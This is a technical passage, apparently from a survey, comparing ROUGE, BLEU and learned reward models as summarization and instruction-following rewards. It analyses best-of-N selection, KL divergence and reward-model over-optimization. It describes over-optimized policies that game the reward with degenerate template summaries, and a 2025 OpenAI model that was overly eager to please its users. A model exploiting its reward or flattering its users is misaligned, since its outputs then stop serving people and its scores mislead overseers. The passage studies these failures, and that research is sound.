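$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives about 3.2 for $N = 64$ and about 6.6 for $N = 2{,}048$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The formula is exact if the model never produces the same output twice, as OpenAI explains in *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022). A summarizer occasionally repeats an output, so the formula slightly overstates the divergence for text.

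Doubling $N$ adds only about 0.7 nats, so best-of-N can't move far from the original model. The final 1.3B policy of 2020, trained with reinforcement learning, ended 18 nats from its supervised model. Best-of-N would need about 180 million samples per post to match that.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can improve summaries by different amounts at the same number of nats, though. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but the policy trained with reinforcement learning had diverged further to reach it. Training also changes the text in ways that don't affect the reward, and these changes add to the divergence.

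### From agreement on pairs to the best of 100

On pairs of summaries by the same 1.3B model, ROUGE agreed with labelers 57.7% of the time and the larger reward model 70.8%. This 13-point gap has large effects on selection. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, illustrates them.

Assume that a measure's scores and the quality that labelers see are jointly normal, so that a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud of points with correlation $\rho$. The probability $p$ that both put a random pair in the same order is then $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which gives

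$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

ROUGE's 57.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, and the reward model's 70.8% to 0.61. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation $\rho$ gives the expected quality of that summary, which is 0.60 standard deviations above the mean for ROUGE and 1.53 for the reward model. The summary with the highest ROUGE score would be better than a random summary from the same summarization model about 67% of the time, and the one with the highest reward about 88% of the time.

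| N | KL divergence | Winner's score above the mean | Quality gain, ROUGE | Quality gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 | 0.56 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 0.60 | 1.53 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 | 3.44 | 0.83 | 2.10 |

*The last three columns are in standard deviations.*

The reward model's gain is about 2.5 times as large as ROUGE's in every row. Under these assumptions, the best of 8 summaries according to the reward model is slightly better than the best of 2,048 according to ROUGE.

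A perfect measure would gain the full 2.51 standard deviations at $N = 100$, which is close to the most that any method could achieve with the same KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed, a method with a KL divergence of $K$ nats can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. At $N = 100$ the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, so the limit is 2.69 standard deviations. Best-of-N itself therefore loses little, and almost all of the loss in the table comes from the measure's errors.

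### Why the summaries that ROUGE selects get worse

The calculation explains why ROUGE's curve is lower, but not why it falls. Expected quality is always $\rho$ times the winner's score, so with any positive correlation it keeps rising with $N$, though more and more slowly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a similar result. They treat the score $s$ as the true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$. If both are normal with mean zero, then

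$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.61, the fraction is 0.37, so only 37% of any increase in the score is a real improvement. The rest comes from scoring errors in the summary's favor, because selecting for a high score also selects for those errors. But the fraction is always positive, so quality should still rise with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall in their own experiments with reward models and concluded that real errors must violate these assumptions.

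The same must be true of ROUGE, unless its decline in the graph is only noise in the labelers' choices. Among the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores, a higher score must go with lower quality, even though the correlation over all summaries is positive. The 57.7% agreement rate doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on random pairs, in which most summaries have ordinary scores, whereas the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries is in about the top 0.05%.

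How often a measure makes large errors therefore matters more than its average accuracy. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a theoretical study of training with a KL penalty, optimizing a flawed reward can still raise true quality without limit if large errors are rare enough (light-tailed). If they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies get an arbitrarily high reward without being better than the original model, because the highest scores come from errors.

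Length is one likely source of such errors in ROUGE. In pairs from the 1.3B model, the longer summary had the higher ROUGE score 58.6% of the time, while labelers chose the longer one 54.4% of the time. By the formula above, ROUGE has a correlation of 0.27 with length, slightly more than its 0.24 with quality. The summary with the highest ROUGE score out of 2,048 would be almost one standard deviation longer than average. Chance word matches are another likely source. Once dozens of candidates cover the main point of a post, the highest score goes to whichever one happens to use the same incidental words as the reference.

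The definition of ROUGE also limits how good the selected summaries can get, although Stiennon and colleagues do not discuss this. The reference itself has the highest possible ROUGE score, so with enough samples from the model, selecting by ROUGE would eventually yield a word-for-word copy of it. Labelers comparing two identical texts could only call it a tie, so the preference rate would end at 50%. If the rate is above 50% at some smaller $N$, it must later fall.

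Unlike ROUGE, a reward model can score a summary above the reference. This matters for Reddit posts, where labelers preferred many model-written summaries to the references.

The ceiling is a weaker explanation for a peak within the first 2,048 samples. A 1.3B model rarely produces anything close to a particular 40-token reference, so selecting among that many samples is still far from returning copies of it. Errors among the highest scores probably explain more of the early decline.

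### Over-optimizing a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before its summaries get worse. They used reinforcement learning to train a series of policies against the earlier 1.3B reward model, which had been trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Each policy had a different value of $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, and labelers compared its summaries with the reference summaries. A lower $\beta$ let the policy diverge further from the supervised model, for example by 19 nats at 0.05 compared with 3.8 nats at 0.10.

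A little optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

The most extreme policy had moved 250 nats. Its summary of a post whose reference is a plain request to learn gymnastics at 28 begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and an unanswered question about old scars use the same template. Someone does something "stubbornly" or "insistently" despite an offer of compromise, followed by three question marks, a list of things it is "negatively effecting", and a misspelled and often obscene plea for help.

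Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still give the rough gist of each post. The hotel reviews that BLEURT had rewarded in translation had no connection with the source. The pleas for help look like an exaggeration of the final 1.3B reward model's bias toward summaries ending in "What should I do?"

Stiennon and colleagues then used the flawed policies to improve the reward model. The final dataset contains about 8,300 comparisons in which both summaries come from one of two policies trained on the earlier reward model, with KL divergences from the supervised model of 9.4 and 19 nats. Labelers' choices could thus train the next reward model to score the bad summaries lower. The final 6.7B policy reached a divergence of 14 nats and the 1.3B policy 18, and labelers preferred both to the reference summaries. ROUGE has no parameters to train, so researchers can correct it only by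 adding references or changing its settings.

The paper's best-of-N results cover only the low end of this range, since the output has moved just 6.6 nats at 2,048 samples. The results show that ROUGE fails earlier than the reward models, but they don't establish that the reward models are safe to maximize.

### What later work found about over-optimization

Human labels are too expensive to trace these curves in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the labelers with a large reward model and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, and optimized a 1.2B-parameter policy against the smaller models.

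With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is half what it would be if it had kept growing at the initial slope $\alpha$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

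Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

The KL penalty was less useful than the experiments of 2019 and 2020 might suggest. Its effect was only equivalent to stopping training earlier. At the same distance from the starting policy, runs with the penalty had no higher gold reward than runs without it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds for summarization, researchers could protect a summarizer equally well by having people check its output during training and stopping when quality falls.

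OpenAI reported in 2022 that in the settings it studied, including summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The final 2020 policies went further. Labelers preferred their summaries to the reference summaries, but this doesn't show that the policies were at their peak quality.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They took the true scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain in true score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

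This growth is so slow that going from 600 comparisons to about 9,700 brings the same improvement as going from 9,700 to about 256,000. For their smallest reward model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variance, while one that grows with $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. But $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, Aouad and colleagues measured quality with another model instead of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

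Over-optimization can also come from meaningless differences in score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, as singles and doubles champions, but one widely used reward model scores them −1.3 and −19.3. It scores Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, slightly above Farah. Even if every correct answer scored above every wrong one, training would still push a policy toward whatever features make one correct answer score higher than another.

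Their remedy is to group answers whose scores are too close to distinguish and give each group a single score. To estimate how uncertain each score is, they run the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off. In their tests on mathematics and following instructions, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the original ones, and was often much better. The problem is worse with ROUGE, since two equally good summaries can easily differ by 10 points.

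Best-of-N results do not necessarily hold for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, but can be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model ranks every summary correctly but gives them nearly identical scores, the summarizer learns very slowly.

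*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the correct response out of four. Accuracy on this test predicted best-of-N results well, but reinforcement learning results less reliably. Performance after reinforcement learning could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem by starting both from the same kind of supervised model. Their best-of-N test is therefore good evidence that reward models rank summaries better than ROUGE does. The claim that reward models are also better for training rests more on experiments that trained summarizers, such as Böhm and colleagues' experiment.

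Over-optimization has also affected products in use. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as common and gives the example of an OpenAI model in 2025 that was too eager to please its users. Before its release, expert testers had reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for this fault.

### The judges, the length and the data

The comparison of agreement rates may have favored the reward models, because the same group of labelers supplied both the training data and the judgments used to test the models. The best-of-N comparison is open to the same objection, because these labelers judged its winners too. They were also an unusual group of readers, since 85% of the 21 who answered an optional survey had a university degree.

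The labelers' habits probably do not explain the whole result. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B model, OpenAI's researchers agreed with ROUGE only 59.1% of the time and with the larger reward model 78.0% of the time, though they are not independent judges either. The decline of the ROUGE curve is harder to attribute to the choice of judges, because all the summaries being compared were selected using ROUGE and judged by the same group.

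Length is a second possible explanation. The policies trained on reward models wrote longer summaries than the references, and within the limit of 48 tokens labelers tended to prefer longer ones. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability $P$ that labelers prefer a summary by system A to one by system B depends on the two systems and on the summaries' lengths $L$:

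$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = a_A - a_B + b \ln \frac{L_A}{L_B}.$$

Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the difference between the systems. After this correction, labelers would still prefer the 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, which is about 5 percentage points lower than before. Length explains about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

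The length correction may remove too much or too little. A longer summary often covers more of the post, which benefits the reader. The formula also assumes that an extra 10% of length helps every system equally, which may not be true.

The best-of-N results answer the length objection better, at least for the comparison with ROUGE. On pairs from the 1.3B model, the two final reward models scored the longer summary higher 52.6% and 54.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for ROUGE. Selecting by ROUGE should therefore produce longer summaries, so a preference for length among labelers would have helped ROUGE more. However, these rates come from random pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues do not report the lengths of the selected summaries.

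Comparing the human-feedback policies with the supervised models cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the human choices, because the policies had both reinforcement learning and tens of thousands of human choices. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses the supervised model without further training. Summaries chosen using the reward models still beat those chosen using ROUGE, so the learned score must be responsible. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning also give similar quality at the same average reward, which suggests that reinforcement learning is mainly a way to get high-scoring summaries with less computation per post, since it needs only one sample once training is over. The training itself took a lot of computation, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B model.

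Best-of-N cannot show whether comparing summaries was the best use of the labelers' time. ROUGE used references that Reddit users had written for free, while the reward models depended on thousands of hours of paid work. The labelers could have spent those hours writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues considered testing this alternative but did not, because writing that many summaries would have cost too much.

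## Summaries that readers prefer and ROUGE ranks low

A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because the reference is bad or because the summary puts the same content in other words. Researchers can replace a bad reference, but ROUGE penalizes paraphrase even when the reference is excellent, because it counts shared words. Four comparisons from 2020 to 2023 help separate the two causes. On news articles, most of the worst errors come from the references.

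### Three copied sentences against the references

The CNN/DailyMail references are the highlights that the news sites print beside an article, and were not written as summaries of its text. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate them from 1 to 7 along with summaries from several systems. These systems included T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, and OpenAI's 6.7B supervised model, both trained on the references. The ROUGE-1 score for lead-3 comes from Sun and colleagues, and the references score 100 by definition.

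| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Labelers' rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 100 | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5 | 43.5 | 5.92 | 316 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 42.5 | 5.40 | 300 |
| Lead-3 | 40.1 | 6.23 | 475 |

Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source, has the lowest ROUGE score and the highest rating. A system that reproduced every reference perfectly would be rated 0.7 points lower than Lead-3.

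Lead-3's advantage comes partly from length, since its summaries are 50% longer than the references and cover more. Among lead-3 summaries, ratings are 0.34 points higher for each additional 100 characters. Lead-3 summaries average 161 characters more than the references, so at the references' average length they would score about $6.23 - 0.34 \times 1.61 = 5.68$, which is still slightly above the references. T5 needs no correction because its summaries are about as long as the references.

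T5 can surpass the references it learned to imitate. One likely reason is that the faults differ from one reference to the next, so a model that writes the most probable summary leaves many of them out. T5 also copies much more, with 69% of its word pairs following the article by the measure described earlier, compared with 37% for the references.

The OpenAI researchers checked whether the labelers had made a mistake. Labelers rated lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the reference in 20 of 143 cases, while the reverse happened in only 7. Of the 20 lower-rated references, 13 left out a key point of the article. Journalists often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset doesn't include headlines. Ten of the 20 references contained information that was not in the article, so at least three had both faults. Style is unlikely to explain the ratings, because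 OpenAI asked labelers to put less weight on how smoothly sentences flow in news summaries.

Without these 20 cases, a seventh of the articles, the references would trail lead-3 by about 0.5 points less, which would close most of the gap. However, removing one side's biggest wins always shrinks its advantage.

Both faults distort ROUGE. Suppose a 40-word candidate shares 20 words with a 50-word reference, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.44. If the reference omits a key point and the candidate adds a ten-word sentence about it, of which one word matches the reference, the candidate's score falls to 0.42. If the reference instead contains a ten-word claim that isn't in the article, adding that claim word for word would raise the candidate's score from 0.44 to 0.60.

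### Preference-trained models on Reddit and on news

Reddit users wrote the reference summaries for their own posts. Labelers preferred summaries from OpenAI's 1.3B human-feedback model to these references 61% of the time, and preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times its size to the references 43% of the time. Labelers gave the top rating of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7B human-feedback model, 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from a supervised model.

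Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scored the human-feedback models slightly below the supervised ones, although readers preferred them. Supervised models learn to write like the reference summaries, which raises their ROUGE scores. Here that does little to improve quality, because labelers gave top ratings to the references hardly more often than to the supervised model's summaries.

The difference in ROUGE is small and depends on the sampling temperature. The supervised models score higher than the human-feedback models at a temperature of 0, which OpenAI also used for the human evaluations, but lower at higher temperatures.

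When models trained on Reddit posts summarize news articles, the human-feedback models get higher ROUGE scores and higher labeler ratings than the supervised models. The labelers' average rating was 5.25 for the 6.7B human-feedback model and 4.41 for the supervised model of the same size. The human-feedback summaries were also longer (175 characters versus 127). Both were much shorter than the references, and in that range extra words usually raise ROUGE. Length also explains some of the labelers' preference, but at most about half of it, based on the slopes OpenAI estimated for these two models.

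ROUGE and human ratings stop agreeing when the comparison includes a model trained on the news references. That model had a much higher ROUGE score than the human-feedback model, but its rating was only 0.15 points higher, at 5.40, and its summaries were 70% longer. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the human-feedback model would do even better if it wrote longer summaries. This is plausible but untested, because its summaries vary too little in length to show how it would do at 300 characters.

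### A preference-trained model with high ROUGE scores

Training on preferences doesn't have to lower ROUGE. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A program cuts a book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one. The model then summarizes groups of these summaries, repeating the process until one remains. Training largely followed OpenAI's 2020 method, except that labelers also wrote the summaries that the model first learned to imitate.

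The researchers tested the models on BookSum, which extends an earlier collection of summaries from CliffsNotes study guides. The table compares them with a T5 model trained on BookSum and with an "oracle", a program that uses the reference summary to pick the sentences of the book that match it best. The "early parts" version was trained on only the opening passages of each book and the summary that combines them.

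| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 46.6 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 0.08 |
| Human feedback, 175B, early parts | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 0.18 |
| Human feedback, 175B, whole books | 41.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.18 |
| T5, 11B, trained on BookSum | 39.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 0.06 |
| Human feedback, 6B, whole books | 36.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 0.12 |

The larger human-feedback models beat T5 on all three ROUGE scores, even though only T5 had trained to imitate these references. Size probably explains much of this, since the 6B model falls below T5 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. Wu and colleagues also chose which summaries to score by length. Their final summaries were much shorter than the references, so they joined and scored the summaries from one level below. They could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the BookSum texts.

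The human ratings are for summaries of different books, the 40 most popular of 2020. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They judged each summary relative to its length, so longer ones had no automatic advantage. The 175B models trained with human feedback scored significantly higher than a 175B model trained only to imitate the labelers' summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were far worse than the human-written ones.

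The 175B models thus do well on both measures, but the measures were applied to different comparisons. Nobody rated T5's book summaries, and the imitation-only model has no BookSum score. The result shows that a model people like can also have a high ROUGE score, but not that ROUGE would have detected the effect of preference training. The oracle's score is a reason not to infer more. It has the highest ROUGE-1 for summaries made by pasting together sentences from the novel, although, as the paper notes, a single sentence of fiction usually describes some small detail.

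The same project also tested having labelers write summaries instead of comparing them, which had been too expensive in 2020. On single passages, a 6B model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. A comparison took a third as long as writing a summary, so the better model also needed only about two thirds of the labelers' hours. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal. Replacing scraped references with carefully written ones therefore helps a supervised model, but beyond some point comparisons are a better use of labelers' time.

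### GPT-3 and the news datasets

The largest gap between ROUGE scores and readers' preferences appeared when researchers stopped training on reference summaries. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to summarize articles in a set number of sentences. They compared its summaries with those of BRIO, which was trained on each dataset's references and had the best published ROUGE scores, and T0, which was trained on many tasks, including standard summarization datasets.

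Three readers per article chose the best and worst of the three summaries, using whatever standard they would apply when browsing the web. The 200 articles came from CNN and the BBC and dated from 2022, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. The ROUGE scores come from 500 older test articles per dataset. The BBC dataset is XSum, which removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference summary.

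| System | CNN: voted best | Voted worst | ROUGE-1 | BBC: voted best | Voted worst | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.5 | 20% | 56% | 49.7 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.1 | 30% | 29% | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.9 | 57% | 15% | 28.8 |

On BBC articles, ROUGE ranks the systems in the opposite order from readers, and the system readers liked best trails by 21 points. This limits the best defence of ROUGE, which is that a gap of 5 to 10 points generally identifies the better system. That rule comes from correlation studies in which nearly all the systems were trained on the same reference summaries, and it fails when only one of the systems being compared was trained on them.

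The votes and the scores cover different articles, but that probably doesn't explain such a large reversal. Length doesn't explain the votes either. GPT-3's summaries were 9 words longer on average, but the correlation between extra length and extra votes was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. However, the readers often disagreed, and the three unanimously picked GPT-3's summary as the best on fewer than 30% of the articles.

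T0 scores higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE by 3 points on CNN, 4 on DailyMail and 15 on XSum, all datasets it was trained on. On Newsroom, the only dataset in the study that T0 was not trained on, it scores 2 points lower than GPT-3. Training on a dataset's references seems to raise a model's ROUGE score by several points, regardless of what readers think of the summaries.

BERTScore and MoverScore, which compare meanings, also rank GPT-3 last of the three on CNN, DailyMail and XSum. Goyal and colleagues thus provide good evidence that GPT-3's news summaries score low mainly because of the references, rather than because ROUGE matches words. The OpenAI comparison of 2020 had left that question open.

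SUPERT and BLANC, two metrics that don't use reference summaries, matched readers' ranking of the three systems on XSum but not on CNN, where they put BRIO above GPT-3. The match on XSum may be a coincidence. Goyal and colleagues noticed that these metrics tend to give lower scores to systems that copy less, and GPT-3 copied more than BRIO from the BBC articles in XSum but less from the CNN articles.

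### Ratings of the references and new ones by freelancers

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) studied how reference quality affects a metric. Crowd workers rated the references and the summaries from 18 model-prompt combinations on 100 articles per dataset. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that agree with the article, and coherence and relevance are rated from 1 to 5. The last three columns give the system-level Kendall correlation between each metric and the ratings.

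| Dataset and quality | References' own rating | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 84% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 37% | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.08 |

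ROUGE-L ranks systems more accurately on qualities that the reference summaries have than on qualities they lack. On XSum, where the references are mostly coherent but only 37% are faithful, it orders about 86% of system pairs correctly for coherence but only about 37% for faithfulness.

The high value for relevance on CNN/DailyMail somewhat overstates how well ROUGE works, because the 18 systems include some very weak ones, such as a small GPT-3 model rated 1.84. ROUGE-L also ranked models trained on the references above language models with better ratings. Among the language models alone, a model that led another by more than 5 ROUGE-L points usually did have better ratings.

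Bad references harm the summaries as well as the scores. When an instruction-trained GPT-3 was shown five XSum references as examples, 77% of its summaries were faithful, down from 97% without them.

Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words. Three of them summarized each article. Crowd workers rated the results much higher than the old references and about level with GPT-3:

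| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, trained on instructions | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Old references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

With the new references, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive. This is the most direct evidence that better references fix ROUGE, but it is weak. The researchers call it an initial study, show the correlation in a graph without giving a coefficient, and tested only faithfulness, the quality on which the old references were worst.

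The improvement comes from removing an advantage that the old references gave unfaithful systems. ROUGE still doesn't detect false statements. Systems trained on the old XSum references learned to imitate their wording and also to add facts as those references did, so unfaithful systems scored higher against them.

### What remains after the references improve

One of the articles in the study, about a Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000, shows both faults at once. Zhang and colleagues print the old reference, a freelancer's summary and two by GPT-3 models. The model without instruction training wrongly calls the bag the most expensive in the world and ends with a stray question about the article's main idea. The instruction-trained model's summary is accurate and coherent. Counting the shared words, a calculation that is not in the paper, gives these ROUGE-1 scores:

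| Summary | Against the old reference | Against the freelancer's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without instruction training | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The old reference consists largely of phrases from the article, and the faulty summary copies many of the same ones. Using the better reference cuts the faulty summary's lead from 0.25 to 0.03. The researchers chose this single article as an illustration, so the exact numbers mean little.

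The correlations in the previous subsection allow a rougher but broader estimate. BLEURT uses the same references as ROUGE-L but doesn't depend on exact words. On CNN/DailyMail, its correlation is higher than ROUGE-L's by 0.09 for relevance and 0.14 for coherence. On XSum, its correlation for relevance is 0.11 higher, but at 0.41 it is still far below the 0.72 that ROUGE-L reaches on CNN/DailyMail, where the references are more relevant. Poor references therefore seem to lower the correlation more than word matching does, although the datasets differ in other ways and nobody tested the differences in correlation for significance.

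Even a good reference gives an unfair advantage to summaries that resemble it, however the two are matched, because readers accept very different summaries of the same article. The freelancers paraphrased, copying passages of about 2 words on average, while GPT-3 copied passages of about 12. Readers who compared the two chose each about equally often overall, but individual readers consistently preferred one or the other, and agreement between readers was close to chance (an alpha of 0.07). One freelancer who also served as a judge paraphrased when writing but preferred GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time.

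For individual summaries, Kryściński and colleagues (2019) and *References Matter* (2025) found weak correlations even with several references, which could in principle cover more of the acceptable versions than one. The freelancers' references did improve a ranking of whole systems. Better references may therefore be enough to make ROUGE usable for comparing systems, but not to make it reliable for scoring a single summary, as training requires.

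The freelancers took 12 to 15 minutes per article and earned $4 for each. At that price, one new reference per article would cost about $46,000 for the CNN/DailyMail test set and more than $1.1 million for the training set. Strong language models can write references for far less, and a 2025 experiment used such references as training targets.

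## Word overlap as a reward for instruction following: the 2025 experiment

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to follow general instructions, using word overlap with a reference answer as the reward. The results were close to those from training with a reward model, and they are the strongest evidence against dismissing overlap rewards altogether. However, training the models to imitate the same references for the same number of steps worked at least as well. In another 2025 experiment, with different references, training on ROUGE-L made the models' answers worse, as judged by GPT-4.

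### BLEU and group-relative policy optimization

The reward was BLEU, the overlap score from machine translation. Lin designed ROUGE around recall, but BLEU uses precision (the share of the candidate that appears in the reference) for runs of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the precision for runs of $n$ words, $c$ the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

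Precision alone would favor very short answers, so the brevity penalty BP lowers their scores. An answer 80% as long as the reference loses 22% of its score, and one half as long loses 63%. Long answers have no separate penalty, but extra words that don't match lower precision. With several references, a match with any of them counts, and $r$ is the length of the reference closest in length to the answer.

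BLEU is stricter about word order than ROUGE-1. If the reference is "the dog bit the man", the candidate "the man bit the dog" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score but a BLEU score of 0, because the two share no run of three words. Chang and colleagues smoothed BLEU so that a lack of longer matching runs does not reduce the score to 0.

The experiment used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (eight here) and each answer receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

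$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

The group average replaces PPO's value function. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so the low, closely spaced BLEU scores of long answers do no harm as long as they rank the eight answers sensibly.

### Agreement with chatbot users

Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. They used 889 pairs of answers, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. The data have no reference answers, so they used nine language models to generate some. The table compares BLEU with two reward models, which take only the prompt and the answer as input.

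| Measure | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

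The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, so BLEU trails it by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With a single reference written by Claude, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did, so the result is not specific to BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either alone, which suggests they make different mistakes.

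The source of the reference mattered more than the number of references. Using five references gained at most about two points over using a single one written by Claude. BLEU's agreement with users fell as the difference in length between the references and the answers being scored grew (a correlation of −0.78 across reference writers). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's.

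Word overlap can detect whether an answer follows instructions about format. One prompt asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and required the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both chatbots correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. The JSON answer scored 8.7 out of 100 on BLEU, and the other scored 2.7. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and coding prompts and did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can take many forms.

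These rates are much higher than the 57.7% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE, but that test used pairs of summaries by the same model. The answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different chatbots, so BLEU can match human preferences by giving higher scores to the chatbot that writes more like Claude or GPT-4o. GRPO has to rank answers by a single model, and Chang and colleagues did not measure agreement on such answers.

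### Choosing hard examples

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 English training prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions with reference answers. People wrote 45% of the reference answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

To find hard examples, they had the model answer all 50,000 prompts before training, computed the BLEU of each answer, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. A smaller test with 1,000 prompts measured the effect of this selection. Its scores are averages over four benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 34.3 before training.

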